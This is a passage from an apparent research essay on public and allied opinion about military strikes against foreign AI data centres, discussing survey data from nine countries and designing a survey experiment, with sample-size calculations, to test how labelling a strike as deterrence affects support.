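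Private companies own most of the world's advanced data centres, and their customers include banks and hospitals. This should reduce support for striking them, because Dill and Schubiger found that Americans preferred military targets to civilian ones. But their respondents were judging attacks that would kill civilians, and nobody seems to have asked whether people object as much to destroying civilian property. If the armed forces also used a data centre, many people might regard it as a military target. Mueller's list of possible preventive attacks also includes assassinating people who work on AI. Respondents who disliked attacks on civilians would presumably object to that much more than to cutting a power line.

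Calling a strike deterrence could affect support mostly by changing beliefs about imminence, legality and blame, since the label could not change how many people die or whether China retaliates. The Iran war suggests that such beliefs are hard to change. Israeli and American officials presented the attack as a response to an imminent threat, yet most voters in two polls saw no such threat. No poll shows what they would have thought if officials had used other words. But opponents of a strike on an AI facility would offer their own labels, so the word "deterrence" alone would probably move support by a few points at most. A clear warning that the target had ignored might increase support more.

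### Why allies might respond differently

*Beyond Killer Robots* is a rare comparison of attitudes to force, AI and the major powers in several allied countries. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine places: China, Taiwan, the United States and six European allies (Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The interviews ran from late January to 2 March 2026, almost entirely before the war with Iran. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint.

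| Country | Own country should do everything, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states | Trusts the US to behave responsibly | Trusts China to behave responsibly | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.01 | 4.64 | 2.90 | 5.59 |
| Britain | 5.35 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 5.60 |
| Finland | 5.55 | 2.92 | 2.80 | 5.54 |
| France | 5.03 | 2.76 | 2.51 | 5.65 |
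| Spain | 4.88 | 3.07 | 3.59 | 5.40 |
| Germany | 4.60 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 5.03 |
| Italy | 4.50 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 4.85 |

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, people in all seven countries tended to support using force to prevent attacks, and British and Finnish respondents supported it more strongly than Americans. People also tended to see unchecked AI as a threat to humanity. These answers do not show support for bombing a dangerous AI project, because the survey had no questions about attacking AI facilities, one country getting superintelligence first, or letting American forces use allied bases. The question about force covered only the general principle, without specifying whether to "prevent attacks" by striking first, stationing troops or making threats.

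The answers about trust may be more useful. None of the six European publics trusted the United States much. Germans and Italians trusted it about as much as they trusted China, and Spaniards trusted it less than they trusted China. If an American president claimed that a Chinese AI system was about to become uncontrollable, many Europeans would be hearing the claim from a government they trusted no more than China's. Confidence in the American president was also the best guide to how countries differed over the war with Iran.

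Fear of Russia seems to shape European views of military AI in a way that rivalry with China does not. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. The researchers found no such link with distrust of China in any of the nine places studied. These are correlations, and supporting AI in one's own armed forces is very different from supporting an attack on another country's AI. Still, the findings give little reason to expect Europeans to see a Chinese data centre as a threat to themselves.

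Allies that host data centres for American companies would have a direct interest in the rules, because if the United States claimed a right to destroy facilities that were training dangerous models, China could claim the same right against American facilities abroad. Iran has already attacked some of these facilities in the Gulf. People living near such sites would probably be less willing than Americans to accept a system of mutual threats, though exposure to retaliation had no consistent effect on support for the Iran war.

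The survey did not cover Japan or South Korea, which host American forces close to China and could face the first retaliation. A public warning might raise support among Americans, who could see it as giving China a fair chance to stop, but lower it among Japanese and South Koreans. Someone living near an American air base in Japan, for example, might see it as giving China time to aim its missiles. Unlike a surprise attack, a warning would also give the Japanese and South Korean governments time to object. South Koreans opposed giving even the UN a right to use force against proliferators, which suggests that fear of retaliation could outweigh any benefit from calling a strike deterrence. But that poll is nearly two decades old, and concern about North Korea may have influenced the answers.

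Many other allies are far from the fighting but depend on the same American companies. If China answered a strike by disabling data centres in Virginia, hospitals and businesses in Europe could lose services that run on them. Few people would think of this before a strike, just as few drivers had felt the effect of the Iran war on its first weekend. Opinion might therefore worsen as services failed, even if calling the strike deterrence had persuaded people at first. Some people might also sympathise with the American side because a Chinese lead could threaten the companies they rely on.

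### An experiment that would answer the question

A survey experiment could measure the effect of the label directly. Every respondent would read about an American missile strike on the same Chinese data centre. The president would call the strike preventive, preemptive or an act of deterrence. In half of the versions, the United States would have publicly warned China months earlier that it would destroy the facility if a specified training run began. Most American allies would approve of the strike in half of the versions and oppose it in the other half. Testing every combination of label, warning and allied approval would require 12 versions.

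All the other facts would have to be the same. The scenario should give the chance of success and the expected number of deaths, and state that China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It should also say when American intelligence expects the AI to become dangerous and how sure it is. Otherwise, respondents who read "preemptive" might assume an earlier danger than those who read "preventive", and the experiment would measure the effect of that assumption as well as that of the word. To check whether the word had still changed that assumption, researchers could ask respondents how soon they thought the danger would come, after they had given their opinion of the strike.

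The versions that combine "deterrence" with no warning would be odd, because a threat China had never heard could not have deterred it. That oddness makes them worth including, because if the word raised support even without a warning, people would be responding to the word itself. If it raised support only after a warning, they would probably be responding to the chance China had to stop.

The two-stage design that Takei and colleagues used would suit this experiment. Respondents who read about a warning could first judge the threat, then learn that China had gone ahead and judge the strike. Those who have just approved of the threat may approve of the strike to be consistent, so half of the group should skip the question about the threat. To measure audience costs as well, researchers would need two more groups who read that the president did not strike, one after a warning and one without.

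The number of respondents depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in the two groups and d is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, which means that it would detect a true difference of size d four times out of five.

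A difference of 5 points would be enough to turn a narrow minority into a majority. When support is around 50%, detecting a difference that size takes about 1,570 people per group. An 18-point gap, like the one UN approval made in the 2004 questions about North Korea, would take only about 120 per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, so an ordinary survey of 1,000 is of little use for testing the effect of labels. Split into two groups of 500, it would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

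Each comparison of two labels can pool the four versions of each label, with and without a warning and with and without allied approval. Three labels with 1,570 people each require 4,710 respondents per country, or about 390 for each of the 12 versions. Estimates of the effects of a warning and of allied approval would be slightly more precise, because each compares one half of the sample with the other. Comparing all three pairs of labels makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this would raise the number needed per label to about 2,100.

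Testing whether the deterrence label works better after a warning is harder because it means comparing two differences. A sample of 4,710 would reliably detect such an interaction only if it was at least about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take four times as many people, nearly 19,000 per country. Researchers with less money could drop the preemption label or accept being able to detect only a large interaction.

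Japan and Britain would be good choices for the two allied countries. Japan is within range of Chinese missiles, while Britain is much farther away but has already had to decide whether to let American bombers use its bases for a disputed war. A survey of 4,710 people in each of the three countries, about 14,100 in total, could detect a difference of about 7 points between two countries in how much a label changed support.

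Japanese and British respondents should read about the position of other American allies, with their own government described as undecided. They should answer one question about whether they approve of the strike and another about whether to let American forces use bases in their country for it, because the answers could differ. Someone might approve of destroying the data centre but not want their country involved, while someone else might oppose the strike but allow use of the bases out of worry that refusing would damage the alliance.
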